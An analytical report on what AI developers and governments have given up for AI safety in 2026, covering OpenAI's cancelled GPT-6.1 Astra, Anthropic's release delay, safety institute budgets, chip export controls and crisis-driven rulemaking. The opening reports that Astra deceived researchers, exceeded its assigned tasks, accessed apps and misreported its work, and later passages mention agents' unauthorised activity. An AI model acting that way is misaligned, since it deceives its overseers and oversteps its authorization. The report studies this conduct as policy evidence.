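OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

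Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October the original would have appeared. Commercial reasons alone could explain the decision, because customers dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, OpenAI advertised the new model as much cheaper than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model and better on a test of professional work. This did not look like an attempt to calm the competition.

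### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay that comes closer to meeting the test. It moved the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security. Dario Amodei said no incident had caused the decision. In his second essay on pacing, he presents the company's voluntary measures as showing that it believes in the rules he wants Congress to pass, so he meant them at least partly to influence others.

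Amodei suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter as long. The company probably thinks it can't wait much longer unless other developers do too.

The cost is hard to judge. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened, a gain of very roughly $90 billion for a company worth around $1.3 trillion. The rise may have had other causes, and investors may still have expected the delay itself to lose money. But if investors reward caution, a delay is weaker evidence that a company is willing to make sacrifices, though it is a more useful precedent because rivals could copy it without upsetting their own investors.

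Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances force its decision.

It is too early to tell whether anyone will follow. Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend its delay. It has also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If another developer postponed a training run and cited Anthropic's delay as a reason, that would be the first clear case of one company's delay leading to another's.

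### What governments have spent on testing

Governments have mostly paid for expertise. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute, a sum that Chatham House says is less than a major developer spends in a week. By 2025 the institute's budget was about £66 million a year. At the rate expected for 2026, the five largest American technology investors would spend that much on capital projects in little more than an hour.

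Other institutes had less funding. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, and Canada promised 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. Chatham House puts the EU's allocation for enforcing and implementing its AI Act at €1 billion, but the Act covers far more than frontier models. These figures date from 2023 to 2025 and may understate current spending.

Britain wanted its AI Safety Institute to lead an international effort, and other countries followed. The United States announced its own institute during the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Canada and South Korea set up theirs in 2024. Britain's spending was much easier to copy than a delay because the cost was low and a government benefits from understanding AI even if no other government does.

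### Chip sales and market access

Export controls have cost far more than the institutes, though most of the loss fell on companies. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge and estimated its lost sales at $2.5 billion in that quarter and about $8 billion in the next.

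When the United States introduced the controls in 2022, officials cited Chinese military uses and surveillance. Preventing accidents was not the main motive. Weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Slowing a rival may reduce some dangers, but it does not show that the United States would slow itself.

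The Trump administration later allowed some of the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue from the H20 and 25 per cent from the more powerful H200. This made it harder to present the controls as a sacrifice for safety. The Netherlands and Japan had adopted similar controls in 2023 after American pressure. China responded by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips.

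The US government's June order against Anthropic was more clearly connected to safety, and it cost an American company up to 18 days of sales. But the government did not ask other countries to do the same, and the order mainly encouraged allies to look for other suppliers.

Few governments have risked losing access to AI to enforce a rule. Italy did in March 2023, when its privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, then restored it with new privacy information and age checks. Within two weeks of the order, European regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. This shows that a country can accept a temporary loss of access and get others to act, though the issue was privacy and ChatGPT was far less important to the economy then than frontier models are now.

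The European Union has kept its rules for frontier AI developers despite American tariff threats, though it has postponed its rules for high-risk uses. This exposes it to a real risk of tariffs, but it is not known to have ordered any developer to withdraw a frontier model. No government is known to have turned away a data centre or a large investment because the developer's safeguards were too weak. Such decisions can be private, so the evidence is too thin to say that this has never happened.

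### Whether it takes a crisis

Chatham House argued in March 2026 that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. A sudden, visible disaster changes what leaders stand to lose. For a short time, ministers or technical experts have more authority than usual, and opponents find it harder to block a decision. But the opportunity passes as attention moves on, so governments need institutions and draft agreements ready beforehand. The new rules will last only if enough of the main actors still benefit from them.

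The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 is one of its examples. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, on early notification of accidents and on assistance after them. They did not adopt a convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, eight years after the explosion.

The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and expertise to respond. Governments strengthened the rules on bank capital and created the Financial Stability Board to monitor the financial system. The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but produced few international rules because no institution had the authority to make them. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official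 count, but disputes over its origin and whom to blame helped prevent a strong agreement.

These cases support the claim that a crisis can help, but all of them are crises, so they cannot show that one is necessary or how often governments make rules without one. The EU adopted its AI Act before any AI disaster, and the landmine convention followed years of campaigning rather than a single shock. Anthropic's measures in April and November show that a company will accept some costs without an incident of its own, although the November delay came after months of public alarm.

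Chatham House expects a crisis to produce lasting reform when the harm is undeniable and falls equally on the major powers, and when the field already has trusted experts and institutions. The incidents of summer 2026 met few of these conditions. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the reported incidents did little lasting damage. The developers that reported them were American, so China could see the incidents as an American failure. Independent experts could explain what had happened, but no international body had the authority to act on their findings.

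The incidents still led developers to disclose more and to promise access for outside evaluators. They also provided a concrete example for Finland and Norway's call, the UN Security Council's session and the US-China incident channel. They were not the only reason for the channel, since the US and China had already agreed in May to talk about AI. The EU's enforcement powers took effect in August, but on a timetable fixed two years before.

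No government responded by accepting a binding limit on its own developers' training, and the United States continued to oppose global rules. So far the response resembles the first months after Chernobyl, when governments agreed to share information before they agreed on how to prevent accidents. A more damaging incident might persuade governments to accept limits, or it might lead them to blame each other's systems and build their own faster. The summer's events were too mild to show which is more likely.

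### Costs and responses compared

| Actor | Cost | Motive | Response by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August and September 2026 | Training pauses of two weeks and 11 days; continuing monitoring costs | Its own incidents and Astra's hacking ability | No known matching pause; its disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A cancelled release, replaced within weeks | The model exceeded its instructions | None known |
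| Anthropic, February 2026 | None; it dropped a promise that could have been costly | Fear of pausing while rivals carried on | OpenAI had already loosened its policy |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | A month-long freeze on changes to training environments; about 150 engineers moved | Its own security and training problems | None known; it gave the details only in August |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Several weeks without some tests and training | Its own incidents | None known |
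| Anthropic, November 2026 | At least six weeks' delay; more than 100 staff moved | Safety, and partly an example for others | Too early to tell |
| Britain | About £66 million a year by 2025 | Expertise and international leadership | Several countries founded institutes |
| United States, chip controls | Billions of dollars in lost sales, mostly Nvidia's | Mainly military and technological advantage | Allies adopted controls under pressure; China retaliated |
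| United States, June 2026 | Up to 18 days of Anthropic's sales | A security flaw | Allies looked for other suppliers |
| European Union | Risk of tariffs and of losing access to models | Safety, among other aims | Most leading Western developers signed its code; few governments copied its law |
| China | No known delay or lost sale for frontier safety | Not applicable | Not applicable |
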